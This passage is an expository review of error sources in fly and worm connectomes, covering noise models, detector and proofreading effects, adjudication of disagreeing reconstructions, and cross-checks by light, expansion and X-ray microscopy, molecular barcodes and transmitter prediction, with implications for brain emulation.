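Schlegel and colleagues built a model to estimate how much of the difference between FlyWire's left and right sides such noise could explain:

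1. They took the recorded edges on the left side and scaled each one up to the weight that a complete map would show. In the left calyx, the completion rate for receiving sites is 52.5%, so an edge of 30 synapses becomes 57.
2. They drew synapses at random from this imaginary complete map until they reached the real completion rate, which imitates unfinished proofreading.
3. They randomly removed some synapses and added false ones, using the detector's published precision of 0.72 and recall of 0.77.
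4. They made a second draw from the same imaginary map, but with the completion rates of the left and right sides swapped. The two draws therefore differ only through technical noise.
5. They repeated this 500 times to find the range of differences that noise produces for edges of each weight from 1 to 30 synapses.

By a rough calculation, about 23 of the 57 synapses in the calyx example would survive both the unfinished proofreading and the detector's misses, and false detections would add about nine, for a total of 32. Random variation is about five synapses in each map's count and about seven in the difference between two maps, so two maps of the same wiring could easily show 30 synapses and 23. FlyWire has an edge with exactly those weights on its left and right sides, and the difference counts as possible noise under the model.

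On average, 65% of the real left-right differences fell within the middle 90% of the range the model produced, rising to nearly 100% for the weakest edges. If the modelled noise were the only cause, about 90% of differences would fall in that range, so something else must also be contributing. The team advises against interpreting differences in weight of 30% or less, because they may be entirely technical.

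A real biological difference of 20% would also fall within the range, and nobody could distinguish it from noise, so we can't conclude that 65% of the variation is error.

The model also treats errors as independent, but many are not. When a reconstruction misses a twig, it also misses all the synapses on it. If synapses in the calyx example went missing in groups of four, the variation caused by unfinished proofreading would double. Schlegel and colleagues describe the differences that the model attributes to biology as a lower bound on biological variability, but some of them could therefore be technical.

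Systematic errors are a bigger problem, because both sides of FlyWire come from one scan and one detector and can contain the same mistakes. Comparing their wiring would not have revealed, for example, that FAFB's left and right were reversed. The correlation of 0.97 within FlyWire therefore does not rule out errors that both sides share. The 30% rule has the same limitation, and differences between maps made with different detectors could exceed 30% and still be technical.

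### Adding the male fly

Berg and colleagues matched 97.5% of the male fly's neurons to a cell type in FlyWire, the hemibrain or an earlier map of a male nerve cord. They revised about 4% of FlyWire's neurons in the process, whereas comparing the hemibrain with FlyWire had led to revisions of over 44% of cell types. They conclude that cell type definitions are converging.

They probably are, but the 4% is a share of neurons and the 44% is a share of types, and a type can contain one neuron or hundreds. The comparison also favored FlyWire's types, because researchers had already checked them on both sides of a brain, whereas the hemibrain's types came from one side.

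The 97.5% match rate is also not an independent test, because the team assigned types in the male mainly by matching its neurons to the older maps. They then used the matched types to compare connections and match more neurons. Proofreaders also often looked at similar neurons together to find inconsistencies. These are sensible ways to make a good map, but they make it more likely to resemble the earlier ones. The match rate shows that nearly every male neuron has a plausible counterpart, but a team that had never seen the older maps might have grouped the neurons differently.

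A third map can help identify which of two others is at fault. In the antennal lobe, where the fly first processes smells, neurons that carry signals onward seemed to get a larger share of their input from smell receptors in the male than in FlyWire's female. The hemibrain, which is also female, resembled the male, so Berg and colleagues concluded that FlyWire was the outlier, very likely because of differences in imaging and segmentation rather than sex.

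They met the same problem on a larger scale when they searched for sex differences in wiring. Because the male map has more detected synapses, they multiplied its edge weights by 0.581 to make them comparable with FlyWire's. They ignored weak edges and looked for differences between the flies that were large compared with the differences between each fly's two sides. This still flagged about 72,000 edges, or 11% of those between cell types that look the same in both sexes.

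The team then reviewed the 500 most common of these types and reclassified fewer than five. Segmentation problems and inconsistent definitions of cell types explained most of the apparent differences. Berg and colleagues note that technical noise often affects both sides of a brain alike, so a test based on left-right consistency can miss it. They doubt that directly comparing two raw connectomes could reveal biological differences.

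Results from other methods also sometimes differ from the connectomes. *Sexual dimorphism in the cell number of the adult Drosophila brain* reports that male and female flies differ in brain cell number, while the connectomes give very similar neuron totals for the two sexes. The mismatch could come from the methods, the fly strains, the kinds of cell counted, or variation between individuals.

### Separating the fly from the software

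*Uncovering Sex Differences in the Drosophila Ventral Nerve Cord Through Connectome Alignment* (Matsliah, Salmon and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the causes of disagreement by comparing the nerve cords of two males with the same genotype. The same group had reconstructed both with the same techniques, so technical differences should be small. Patterns of connection were largely the same, but 34% of the 3,425 shared cell types contained different numbers of neurons in the two flies.

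One team matched neurons using only their wiring, not their shape or position, and also applied the method to a female nerve cord. Wiring and shape pointed to different cell types for 2,899 of the cord's roughly 13,000 internal neurons. An expert on the team reviewed all of these and preferred the wiring match in about 75% of cases and the shape match in about 22%. Matching therefore adds its own errors, and a wrong match can make two correct reconstructions seem to disagree.

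*Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (Yad and Nabila, 2026) compared different reconstructions of the same fly. The study covered the few hundred neurons that track which way a fly is heading, in maps of four flies: the male, the hemibrain, FlyWire, and the female that Bates and colleagues mapped. For three of these flies, it also examined alternative versions that differed in only one processing step. It measured the distance between wiring patterns on a scale where 0 means identical and deleting a random 10% of connections produces a distance of about 0.03.

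| What changed | Distance between the two versions |
|---|---|
| Rules for filtering connections, same fly | 0.022–0.038 |
| Proofreading release, male fly | 0.000 |
| Proofreading release, Bates and colleagues' female | 0.104 |
| Synapse detector, FlyWire | 0.084–0.090 |
| The fly | 0.108–0.212 |

Switching the synapse detector changed FlyWire's wiring diagram by 78 to 83% of the smallest difference between two flies. Other distance measures gave 56 to 115%. Much of the apparent difference between individual flies in this circuit could therefore come from software.

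This result covers only one circuit and comes from a preprint. Only one fly had two detectors to compare, and one of those detectors is an older program. We also can't subtract the detector's effect from the distance between flies to get the biological difference, because the two may overlap. In three other pairs of flies, the distance was well above any difference produced by changing the detector.

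Yad and Nabila also trained simple network models to hold a heading using the wiring from each map, and found that a model trained on one map failed on the others. This failure is weak evidence about the maps, because the models were so finely tuned that changing every connection weight by 1% raised their error from below 1 degree to between 10 and 28 degrees.

In a second set of models, trained with noise to make them sturdier, changing the synapse detector was about as disruptive as changing the fly. After the researchers moved each model to a new map and readjusted about 30 settings, the typical error was 61 degrees if only the detector had changed and 57 degrees if the fly had changed. Guessing gives an error of 90 degrees.

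### Correcting toward the typical brain

Knowing what a typical brain looks like helps people find errors. When a neuron's main branch stopped suddenly in FAFB, Schlegel and colleagues sometimes found the missing part by looking at the neuron's counterpart on the other side of the brain. An AI builder that had learned from many brains could do this far more often, but it might also correct things that were not mistakes.

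FlyWire has one neuron of a certain visual type in each optic lobe. When researchers mapped the male fly's right optic lobe, they could not find the neuron. It was later found on the left, and Berg and colleagues concluded that the right side had probably developed without it. A builder that expected one neuron on each side would have had a reason to assemble the missing one from loose fragments.

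Correcting a reconstruction toward the typical brain is tempting because it usually improves accuracy. Suppose 0.4% of a brain's 100,000 neurons take an unusual route, about the share of oddities that Schlegel and colleagues found in FlyWire's central brain. Suppose also, for illustration, that a builder relying only on unclear images misjudges 5% of neurons, ordinary and unusual alike. That builder makes 5,000 mistakes. A builder that always chooses the typical route makes only 400, but it gets every unusual neuron wrong.

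A builder that weighed both kinds of evidence correctly would also overrule the images. About 5,360 neurons would appear in the images to take an unusual route, but only 380 of them really would, so overruling the images would be right 93% of the time. Clearer images would change this, so the danger is greatest where the scan is poor.

If the builders had all learned from the same typical brains, each would erase the same 400 neurons, so comparing builders would not reveal the problem, as with shared training labels.

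This might be tolerable for a fly connectome, since most researchers want to know about flies in general. But for an emulation of a particular person, the differences between that brain and others presumably matter most. People's memories and skills probably depend on wiring details that can't be predicted from other brains. Even in flies, Kenyon cells receive a largely random selection of smell inputs, so other flies are a poor guide to any particular cell's inputs. A builder that filled in such details from other people's brains could produce a convincing human mind that was not the right person's.

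A safer approach is to use the typical brain to choose which places to check, then decide from the images what is there. When a neuron in FlyWire seemed unusual, Schlegel and colleagues proofread it carefully to rule out a wrong split or merge, then labelled real oddities separately from damage to the sample. Builders could likewise report what the images show separately from what they would expect based on other brains. A project could also include at least one builder that had never learned from complete brains. It would make more mistakes than the others, but comparing its reconstruction with theirs would reveal places where they had followed expectation instead of the images.

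## Settling disagreements between reconstructions of the same tissue

Factual disagreements between two reconstructions of one scan can't be biological, unlike differences between maps of two flies. To learn from these disagreements, a project has to measure them, trace each one to the place in the images that caused it, and decide which reconstruction was right.

### How to measure the difference

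Variation of information treats a segmentation as a way of sorting voxels into groups. Plaza and Funke (2018), in *Analyzing Image Segmentation for Connectomics*, define it for a segmentation S and a reference G as:

VI(S, G) = H(S|G) + H(G|S)

Suppose you pick a voxel at random and learn which neuron it belongs to in G. H(S|G) is the extra information, in bits, that you need on average to name its segment in S. It rises when S cuts neurons into pieces. H(G|S) is the information you need on average to name the neuron in G once you know the segment in S, and it rises when S merges neurons. Both terms are zero if the segmentations are identical.

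Expected run length is the average distance over which a neuron's reconstruction stays free of errors. It is calculated by picking random points on the neuron's skeleton, a line drawing of its branches, and averaging the lengths of the unbroken pieces around them. A piece that belongs to a merged segment usually counts as zero.

The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). Measured by volume, precision is the share of a reconstructed neuron's voxels that belong to the real neuron, and recall is the share of the real neuron's voxels that the reconstruction contains. Researchers can also calculate the score from synapses.

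The choice of measure matters a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a block of tissue contains 10,000 synapses and 100 neurons of equal volume, each with 1 millimetre of cable. Two, A and B, are axons that enter from elsewhere, and each makes 2,000 of the synapses. One builder gets everything right except for a leak of a few voxels that merges A with B. Another makes no false merges but omits 50 end twigs from every neuron. The twigs hold only 2% of each neuron's volume and 5% of its cable, but half of the block's receiving sites.

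| Measure | A merged with B | Twigs missing |
|---|---|---|
| Variation of information (0 is perfect) | 0.02 bits | 0.25 bits |
| Expected run length (1 mm is perfect) | 0.98 mm | 0.90 mm |
| Average F1 by volume | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Synapses with the right neuron at both ends | 60% | 50% |

Both reconstructions look good on the first three measures, since lumping the whole block into one segment would score 6.6 bits. Yet the merge gives 40% of the synapses a sender that does not exist. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* explains that FlyWire assigns each neuron a single transmitter by combining the predictions for all its outgoing synapses. If A excites its targets and B inhibits them, an emulation built with this method would also have 2,000 synapses with the wrong sign. Merging two neurons with hardly any synapses would produce the same scores on the first three measures but do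 almost no harm.

Plaza and Funke therefore proposed measuring connections directly. Their method matches each real neuron to at most one segment, then counts how many of the real connections the segments reproduce. They tested two automatic segmentations of part of the fly's visual system against a proofread version. The newer one reproduced 33% of the connections with at least ten synapses and the older one reproduced 9%, a much clearer difference than they got with variation of information.

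All these scores assume that one of the two segmentations is correct. Two builders reconstructing the same human brain would have no such reference, but they could still compare their results with each other. Variation of information would measure how much the two segmentations differ, and its two terms would show which one splits neurons more, but not which one is right.

### Reading the same images twice

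The FlyWire team checked its proofreading by mixing 826 randomly chosen neurons from the central brain into a pool of 3,106 segments that might need more work. Expert proofreaders reviewed the whole pool without knowing which neurons had been added to measure quality. Comparing the 826 neurons before and after the review gave an average F1 score of 99.2% by volume.

This is good evidence that another round of the same work would change little. It is weaker evidence that the neurons are correct, because the reviewers started from the finished reconstruction and any error they overlooked counted as correct. The score is also measured by volume, so it barely reflects the many twigs that FlyWire's proofreaders left unattached.

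Garner, Kind and colleagues (2024), in *Connectomic reconstruction predicts visual features used for navigation*, proofread 113 of the 441 neurons of one visual type on the right side of FlyWire in three rounds. After a quick first round, two proofreaders each worked carefully through half of the neurons and then swapped halves. The later rounds added much less volume than the first and did not change any main branch. Swapping protects against one person's habits, but the second proofreader still edited the first one's result.

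People who start from raw images agree less. In *Computer Assisted Assembly of Connectomes from Electron Micrographs* (Xu, Jarrell and colleagues, 2013), two people separately marked synapses in the same images of a male *C. elegans*, a nematode worm. Of 119 synapses, they marked 41% identically. They disagreed about the size of 25% and about a receiving cell for 20%, and only one of them marked the remaining 14%. The causes included faint synapses and uncertain gap junctions, which Xu and colleagues consider impossible to resolve from the images.

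Many disagreements between reconstructions shrink when all the synapses between two neurons are counted together as one connection. Three people reconstructed the neuron PVX, which has 420 synapses with 55 other neurons. Xu and colleagues measured the strength of each connection by the number of image sections its synapses span, and the three reconstructions typically differed by one or two sections. Xu and colleagues estimated the uncertainty at around 10% for connections of ten sections or fewer and 2% for those of 40 or more. The 10% figure seems too low for the weakest connections, since one or two sections is 20 to 40% of a connection that spans five.

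The longest-running case concerns the hermaphrodite *C. elegans* worm, which has 302 neurons. Sydney Brenner's group published its wiring in 1986, after tracing its neurons by hand through paper prints. Cook, Jarrell and colleagues annotated the hermaphrodite prints again in *Whole-animal connectomes of both Caenorhabditis elegans sexes* (2019). Their map has 6,334 connections between neurons, compared with 2,990 in an earlier revision of the 1986 data, according to *Communities in C. elegans connectome through the prism of non-backtracking walks*.

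Some of that increase may come from counting rules. The newer total counts every connection as either chemical or electrical, whereas the older one leaves 232 over, presumably because they are both. But *Developmental trajectory of Caenorhabditis elegans nervous system governs its structural organization* found substantial differences between the new map and an older one, especially many additional gap junctions near the tail. Gap junctions are among the structures that Xu and colleagues found ambiguous. The two teams may therefore have required different amounts of evidence before marking one, and rereading the same prints cannot show which standard was better.

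| Comparison | Where the second version started | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FlyWire review, 826 neurons | The finished reconstruction | F1 of 99.2% by volume |
| Garner and colleagues, 113 neurons | The previous round | No change to main branches |
| Hand tracing and a flood-filling segmentation of FAFB, 525 neurons | Raw images | No merge errors in 491 neurons |
| Xu and colleagues, 119 worm synapses | Raw images | 41% marked identically |
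| Cook and colleagues, hermaphrodite worm | The original prints | 6,334 connections against 2,990 |

Only the last three comparisons repeated the work from the images. The comparison with hand tracing is the most independent in method, since people made one version and a network made the other, but it covered only two types of neuron with branches near the network's training data. Xu and colleagues' annotators worked in one laboratory with the same software. Cook's team could consult the earlier map, and one member, David Hall, had helped to assemble an older version. We can't tell from the table how much independence alone lowers agreement, because the comparisons also differ in species and in what they measured.

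### An adjudication procedure

Adjudication means using further evidence to decide which of two disagreeing reconstructions is right. Fly and worm researchers already use parts of the following procedure, but applying it to AI builders is an inference.

1. Locate the difference. A leak of a few voxels can change which neuron millions of distant voxels belong to, so a list of mismatched voxels is of little use. Plaza and Funke divide the volume into blocks and relabel the pieces within each block as if the rest of the brain did not exist. Most blocks then match again, and those that still differ are likely to contain the fault. A project should investigate the differences that affect the most synapses first.

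2. Classify it. Some disagreements are about definitions, such as whether to count sending or receiving sites, and the builders need a common rule to settle them. Others are slight shifts in a boundary, which Plaza and Funke ignore by allowing a margin of two pixels. The rest are factual, such as splits, merges, missed synapses and different readings of damaged tissue.

3. Return to the raw images. The aligned volume may contain a misalignment or a section that software copied or invented. An adjudicator should look at the original pictures, align the area again, and follow both fragments for some distance on either side. Where the physical section survives, a technician could image it again at higher resolution.

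4. Bring in evidence that neither builder used. Some of it may be in the same scan. A neuron has one cell body, so if a proposed join produces an object with two, the builder has merged two cells. Two fragments whose synapses appear to release different transmitters probably belong to different neurons, although some neurons release more than one. Other microscopes and molecular labels can provide evidence from outside the scan.

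5. Decide without knowing which builder gave which answer. The adjudicator should see the two versions in random order, without the builders' scores or the number of builders on each side. It should also be free to answer "neither" or "cannot tell". Mixing in some places where the builders agreed would discourage it from assuming that every case contains a mistake.

6. Record the answer, the evidence and the confidence. Xu and colleagues' software stores who made each annotation, when, and how certain they were. A later checker can then reopen the doubtful decisions first, and test whether answers given with 90% confidence turn out to be right about 90% of the time.

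This procedure misses errors that both builders made, but a project can catch some of those by looking for biologically implausible results. Plaza and Funke count fragments too small to be a neuron ("orphans") and synapses that a neuron makes with itself. Such synapses are rare in nature and can indicate that the reconstruction wrongly merged two neurons. When they compared one fly dataset with its proofread version, the neuron with the most of these synapses was the fourth worst segmented.

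### When a majority is wrong

With three or more builders, a project could settle disagreements by vote instead of investigating them. Voting barely helps where the images are unclear, and a simple majority can be the wrong rule even when the images are clear and the builders' errors are independent.

A majority vote can reject real branches when people miss them more often than they follow false ones. When three teams traced the same neuron in FAFB, they differed only in which fine twigs they missed. Suppose that a person misses a real branch 30% of the time but follows a false one only 1% of the time, and that half of the possible branches are real. If five people trace a neuron independently and two of them follow a particular branch, a majority vote would reject it, even though it has about a 99% chance of being real. If only one of the five had followed it, the chance would be about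 37%.

*High-accuracy neurite reconstruction for high-throughput neuroanatomy* (Helmstaedter, Briggman and Denk, 2011) describes a method for reconciling human tracings. Several people trace each neuron as a skeleton, and a statistical model of how annotators' decisions depend on the real connections combines their work into a consensus. The model also estimates how reliable the consensus is, so a project can assign more tracers to the difficult places instead of tracing everything the same number of times.

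The consensus step in the flood-filling segmentation of FAFB used a different rule, joining two pieces only if all five of its input segmentations had joined them. A wrong merge therefore survived only if all five had made it, but the rule also produces more splits. If each segmentation independently missed 2% of the true joins, the consensus would miss almost 10%. This tradeoff is often worthwhile because proofreaders can join pieces more easily than they can untangle a large merged object. But the five segmentations came from versions of one network, so they could easily make the same wrong merge.

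Majority votes can also contradict one another. Suppose three builders consider fragments X, Y and Z. The first joins only X and Y, the second joins only Y and Z, and the third joins all three. By two votes to one, X and Y belong to the same neuron, Y and Z belong to the same neuron, and X and Z belong to different neurons. These results can't all be true, so someone has to examine the three fragments together.

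### When the images cannot decide

Some disagreements will remain after everyone has looked at all the evidence. Choosing one version would hide the uncertainty from later users of the emulation. A project could instead keep both versions and test whether the choice changes how the emulation behaves.

A project could estimate the effect of each disputed join by running, say, 200 emulations and randomly including or omitting each join in each one. Running every combination would be impossible, since 40 disputed joins allow over a trillion. About 100 of the emulations would include any given join and the rest would not, so the difference between the two groups' averages would estimate that join's effect. The project would have to compare this with how much identical emulations diverge because of noise. It would also need to test some joins together, because two errors might matter only in combination.

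If the choice between reconstructions has no detectable effect on the emulation, the project can leave it open for the behaviours it tested, though a disputed connection might still affect a memory that no test used. If the choice does have an effect, recordings from the living brain might favour one version. Without such recordings, the project can only honestly report a set of emulations that fit the evidence equally well.

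Sensitivity to a disputed join can also come from a fault in the model. Yad and Nabila's heading models failed when every connection weight changed by only 1%, and in such a model almost any disputed join would seem important.

### Why the adjudicator has to be independent

People could settle many disputes even if they could not follow how a builder worked, because whether two fragments belong together is a small, local question. But reconstructions of a human brain could disagree in far too many places for people to check, and some disputes would depend on cues that people cannot see. An AI system would then have to judge most disputes.

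If the system that settles disagreements resembles one of the builders, it will tend to favour that builder's mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two equally good builders disagree at 200 places, and each is wrong at 100 of them. An independent adjudicator that errs 5% of the time would decide 10 of the 200 wrongly. If the adjudicator instead shares a base model with the first builder, and repeats 60% of that builder's errors but accepts only 5% of the second builder's, it would decide 65 places wrongly and side with the first builder in 155 of the 200 disputes. The project would conclude that the first builder was much better, and might trust it wherever the evidence was unclear. Hiding the builders' names would not help, because the bias comes from how the adjudicator reads the images.

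The adjudicator needs a different base model and different training labels from all the builders, and preferably evidence they never had. People could check a random sample of its decisions using better images, and calculate its error rate separately for the disputes each builder lost. A large gap between those rates would suggest that the adjudicator tends to make the same mistakes as one of the builders.

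The builders should not learn from the adjudicator's decisions while the project is still comparing them, because those decisions would become shared training data.

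## Checking a reconstruction with other imaging and molecular methods

An electron microscope image of a stained brain mainly shows where heavy metals have settled, so most individual proteins are invisible. A staining fault, such as the dark neurons in FAFB, affects every reconstruction built from the same images. Other methods detect different signals, such as light from an antibody attached to one particular protein, so they are likely to fail in different places.

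Even a fairly poor second method can help if its errors are unrelated to the scan's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scan leads every builder to the wrong answer on 0.1% of yes-or-no questions about the wiring, and that a second method independently gets 5% wrong. Both would be wrong on only 0.005% of questions, but they would disagree on about 5.1%, and the scan would be wrong in only about 2% of those disagreements. A crude method is therefore better for testing places that somebody already doubts, or for finding large errors, than for checking every synapse in a brain.

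### Light microscopy of single neurons

An ordinary light microscope resolves details 200 to 300 nanometres across and about 1,000 nanometres deep, which is too coarse to separate neighbouring axons if they all glow. Fly researchers therefore engineer flies in which only a few scattered neurons make a fluorescent protein, so each one stands out against a dark background. The images show where a neuron's main branches go, but not its individual synapses.

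*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* describes an early test of the FlyWire team's proofreading. The team compared its reconstructions with light microscope images of neurons whose shapes hardly vary between flies, and found that proofreading could give accurate results. This kind of comparison can expose a missing main branch, or an extra one that belongs to another cell, but it is little use for checking fine twigs.

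Light microscopy can also reveal that a whole neuron is missing from a catalogue. In *A comprehensive neuroanatomical survey of the Drosophila Lobula Plate Tangential Neurons*, Zhao, Nern and colleagues (2023) searched the right side of the FAFB brain for a family of large visual neurons. They first reconstructed the neurons with large axons leaving the relevant region, but they missed some this way. They then looked through light microscope images of neurons in other flies and used landmarks in those images to find the missing cells in the electron microscope scan. The final catalogue had 58 neurons. They later found counterparts on the left side in FlyWire, but only after substantial editing of its reconstruction.

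When two labelled neurons from different flies look slightly different, the images alone can't show whether the neurons belong to different cell types or to one type that varies.

### Expansion microscopy

Expansion microscopy does not need such sparse labelling, and a recent version called LICONN (light-microscopy-based connectomics) can show every neuron. Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025), in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, embedded mouse brain tissue in a series of gels that swelled it about 16-fold in each direction, giving an effective resolution of around 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth. A dye that attaches to most proteins showed the cells, and antibodies marked particular molecules.

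Tavakoli and colleagues tested LICONN tracing on mice in which some neurons also made a fluorescent protein. Two people traced 37 stretches of axon, 880 micrometres in total, without seeing the fluorescence, then compared their tracings and agreed on one version. The agreed version left the true path once, a rate of 1.1 errors per millimetre. One error is too few to give a reliable rate, but at this rate a 10-centimetre human axon would contain about 110 errors. In a similar test, the same two people correctly identified 259 of 289 dendritic spines, the small bumps on which most excitatory synapses sit. For now, LICONN looks more useful for checking local wiring than for following long axons.

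The comparison with electron microscopy was much less direct. Tavakoli and colleagues found that the density and size of spines resembled published electron microscope measurements from other animals. Matching averages is weak evidence that individual connections are right, because reassigning every synapse to a random neighbouring axon would make the wiring wrong without changing the density of synapses.

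Antibodies provide a stronger check on whether synapses excite or inhibit. Tavakoli and colleagues labelled SHANK2, a protein on the receiving side of excitatory synapses, and gephyrin, its counterpart at inhibitory ones. No synapse had both. Researchers who map mouse cortex with electron microscopes often classify axons by where their synapses are, since excitatory axons tend to form synapses on spines and inhibitory ones on the dendrite's shaft. The antibodies broadly supported this rule, with only SHANK2 at 95.7% of spine heads and gephyrin at 93.5% of shaft synapses. The remaining shaft synapses were excitatory, though the sample contained only about 30 shaft synapses in total. Any two builders that applied the rule to single synapses would misclassify the same exceptions.

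A missing label is weaker evidence than a visible one. About 2% of spine heads had the dense patch typical of an excitatory synapse but neither label, either because the protein was missing or because the antibody failed to mark it.

Antibodies could also reveal structures that an electron microscope scan misses. LICONN showed gap junctions between astrocytes, a kind of glial cell, by labelling one of their proteins. Gap junctions between neurons mostly contain a different protein, so they would need a different antibody.

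LICONN also suggests a way to train builders without human annotators. Tavakoli and colleagues trained a network to predict the locations of synaptic proteins from the general protein image, using antibody measurements as labels. Its predictions matched human-marked synapses with an F1 score of 0.92. A builder trained this way would not inherit annotators' habits the way the FAFB synapse detector did from CREMI. But the team traced the neurons with a flood-filling network, the same kind that traced the hemibrain and the male fly, so LICONN's images are more independent than its software.

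### X-rays

X-ray imaging works on an intact block, so it can catch errors that arise when technicians cut a brain, such as lost, torn or misplaced sections. It is a less independent check on staining, because these X-ray images show electron density, which in stained tissue depends heavily on the same metals the electron microscope detects. A neuron with a staining fault might therefore look odd in both kinds of image.

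In *Nondestructive X-ray tomography of brain tissue ultrastructure*, Bosch, Aidukas and colleagues (2025) X-rayed a piece of mouse brain, then imaged the same piece using electron microscopy with ion-beam milling. Annotators judged whether each of 240 random cubes of tissue, one micrometre wide, contained a synapse. Compared with the electron microscope images, the X-ray judgements had a recall of 65% and a precision of 80%. In a separate blind test on five dendrites, annotators working from the X-ray images found 225 of 338 synapses.

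The test showed that X-raying the tissue first left membranes and other fine structures intact. Because the test used the electron microscope images as the reference, it does not show which method was right where the two differed.

Resolution is the main obstacle. Bosch and colleagues reached 38 nanometres, but in a sample of only about 10 by 10 by 5 micrometres. The radiation dose rises with the fourth power of the improvement in resolution, so reaching 10 nanometres would take about 200 times as much radiation, roughly 50 times the highest dose their samples withstood. Other researchers had imaged thin branches at about 100 nanometres in a cube 100 micrometres wide. Images like these could show whether a thick axon continues across a gap in the sections, but they would be much less reliable for thin ones. *Scaling up X-ray holographic nanotomography for neuronal tissue imaging* (Livingstone,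 Bosch and colleagues, 2025) identifies speed, image quality and sample size as the limits to overcome.

Coarser scans are already fast. *Quantifying Mesoscale Neuroanatomy Using X-Ray Microtomography* describes a six-minute scan of a millimetre-scale piece of cortex, prepared so that it could later be imaged by electron microscopy. The scan's pixels were 0.65 micrometres wide, small enough to show cracks and cell bodies but not synapses.

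X-rays also make it possible to scan a sample again. *Experimental comparison of X-ray ptychographic and holographic nanotomography of metal-stained neuronal tissue* (Pacureanu, Thies and colleagues, 2025) imaged the same stained sample with two X-ray techniques at two different facilities. A project could also X-ray unstained tissue, so that the check does not depend on the same stain. *Hard X‐Ray Nanoholotomography* (Khimchenko, Bikis and colleagues, 2018) did this with human brain tissue, using voxels as small as 25 nanometres, though the actual resolution may be coarser than the voxel size.

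### Molecular barcodes

If each neuron carried its own molecular label, a builder could check whether two fragments belong to the same neuron without seeing the tissue between them. *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* (Park, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, PRISM, developed at the research organisation E11 Bio in California. The team injected a mouse's hippocampus with a mixture of viruses, each carrying the gene for one of 18 protein tags. Each infected neuron produced a random subset of the tags, which spread through its branches and served as a barcode. The team then expanded the tissue fivefold and stained it in rounds, washing off one set of antibodies before applying the next.

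E11 Bio (2025) chose protein barcodes because only a few hundred fluorescent colours can be told apart, and RNA and DNA barcodes are not abundant enough throughout a cell to trace its shape.

Of 298 cell bodies in the imaged volume, 146 had at least one tag, and 120 of those had a barcode that no other cell shared. Barcodes would miss a false join between two neurons with the same barcode. From the published counts, 20 of the 10,585 possible pairs of labelled cells matched, or about one in 530, so barcodes should reveal nearly all false joins between labelled neurons. But about half the cells were unlabelled, so about a quarter of random pairs would have no tags in either cell, and barcodes could not tell those cells apart. Tags are probably also harder to read in a thin branch than in a cell body.

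Barcodes improved automatic proofreading overall but introduced a few merge errors. In a test area, Park and colleagues used them to rejoin fragments that the segmentation had split. On a normalised version of variation of information, the part caused by splits fell from 0.144 to 0.057, while the part caused by merges rose from 0.010 to 0.029.

The paper's eightfold improvement in tracing is relative to images of a single fluorescent protein, not to electron microscopy. Park and colleagues also say that barcodes can reconnect branches across gaps of hundreds of micrometres, but they tested this on gaps simulated in their images.

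Eighteen tags allow 262,144 combinations, so each barcode would occur in over 300,000 neurons on average across a human brain. Even if each tag appeared independently in half of all neurons, it would take about 43 tags to give 99% of human neurons a unique barcode. Local checks can use fewer tags, since a builder only has to distinguish a fragment from its neighbours. E11 Bio (2024) plans to combine barcodes with LICONN, which could help where one method gives unclear results.

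### Predicting transmitters from electron micrographs

The transmitter a neuron releases largely determines whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. Neural networks can predict the transmitter from electron microscopy images of fly synapses, using cues that people cannot see. Nils Eckstein and colleagues therefore had to get the training labels for *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster* from other experiments.

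Eckstein and colleagues collected 356 cell types from 21 studies that had identified the transmitter, mostly with antibodies and sometimes by measuring RNA. Those studies used flies genetically engineered to make particular neurons glow, so the shape of each type was also known. Eckstein and colleagues found neurons with the same shapes in FAFB and the hemibrain, then labelled every synapse of each neuron with the transmitter reported for its type. This assumes that a neuron releases the same main transmitter at all its synapses.

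The network classified each synapse as using one of six transmitters, based on a cube of the image 640 nanometres wide around the sending site. Eckstein and colleagues trained it on about 70% of the synapses and tested it on whole neurons excluded from training.

| What they scored | FAFB or FlyWire | Hemibrain |
|---|---|---|
| Single synapses | 87% | 78% |
| Neurons, by a vote of their synapses | 94% | 91% |
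| Cell types with a known transmitter | 91% | 91% |

If mistakes at different synapses were independent, a vote of 31 synapses with 87% accuracy at each would almost never be wrong, but the actual votes were wrong for about 6% of neurons. The mistakes were concentrated in particular neurons, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict.

The score for cell types is a weaker test than it looks because 356 of the 624 FlyWire types it covers were also a source of labels. The team found the other 268 later. The optic lobes, which process vision, are a better test because they supplied few of the training examples. There the network correctly classified 96% of roughly 29,000 neurons that release acetylcholine, 87% of 3,600 that release GABA, and 91% of 1,600 that release glutamate.

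Molecular evidence also contradicted some predictions. Earlier experiments had shown that Kenyon cells release acetylcholine, but the network predicted dopamine in both FlyWire and the hemibrain. Eckstein and colleagues had left these cells out of the training data because their synapses look unusual. The network also correctly classified only 33% of known serotonin cell types in FlyWire and 38% in the hemibrain. All the serotonin examples from FAFB came from five neurons.

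The method made the same Kenyon cell error in both scans, even though they came from different flies and different kinds of microscope. Its predictions for the two scans agreed on 95% of 2,626 matched cell types, but this shows that the method is consistent, not that it is accurate. The network's confidence scores tended to be lower for neurons whose counterparts received a different prediction, so a project could use those scores to decide which neurons to test with antibodies.

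### When the sign of a connection is wrong

Giving a connection the wrong sign causes a larger error than leaving it out. Suppose a neuron receives 100 excitatory and 60 inhibitory synapses of equal strength, for a net input of +40. Omitting an inhibitory connection with ten synapses raises the net input to +50, but treating it as excitatory raises it to +60. Misidentifying a neuron's transmitter can also reverse the sign of all its outgoing connections.

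Some transmitter errors are harmless in a simple model. The network most often confuses GABA with glutamate, which, like GABA, is inhibitory in most reported examples from the fly's central brain. This confusion would usually not affect a model that treats both as inhibitory.

Glutamate can excite or inhibit neurons, so identifying it as the transmitter does not show which effect it has. Eckstein and colleagues calculated that about 80% of neurons in the central brain make RNA for both an inhibitory glutamate receptor and at least one excitatory one. The effect may depend on which receptors are at each synapse, and the network does not identify receptors.

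In one of their examples, a neuron called MBON26 connects to a descending neuron that controls turning, both directly and through another neuron that probably releases glutamate. They reason that activating MBON26 on one side should turn the fly towards that side if glutamate only inhibits, and away from it if glutamate only excites. They suspect that it does both in this circuit, which would make the turn away stronger. Two builders could therefore agree on every synapse in the circuit and still produce emulated flies that turn in opposite directions, or that both turn the wrong way because the builders made the same wrong assumption about glutamate.

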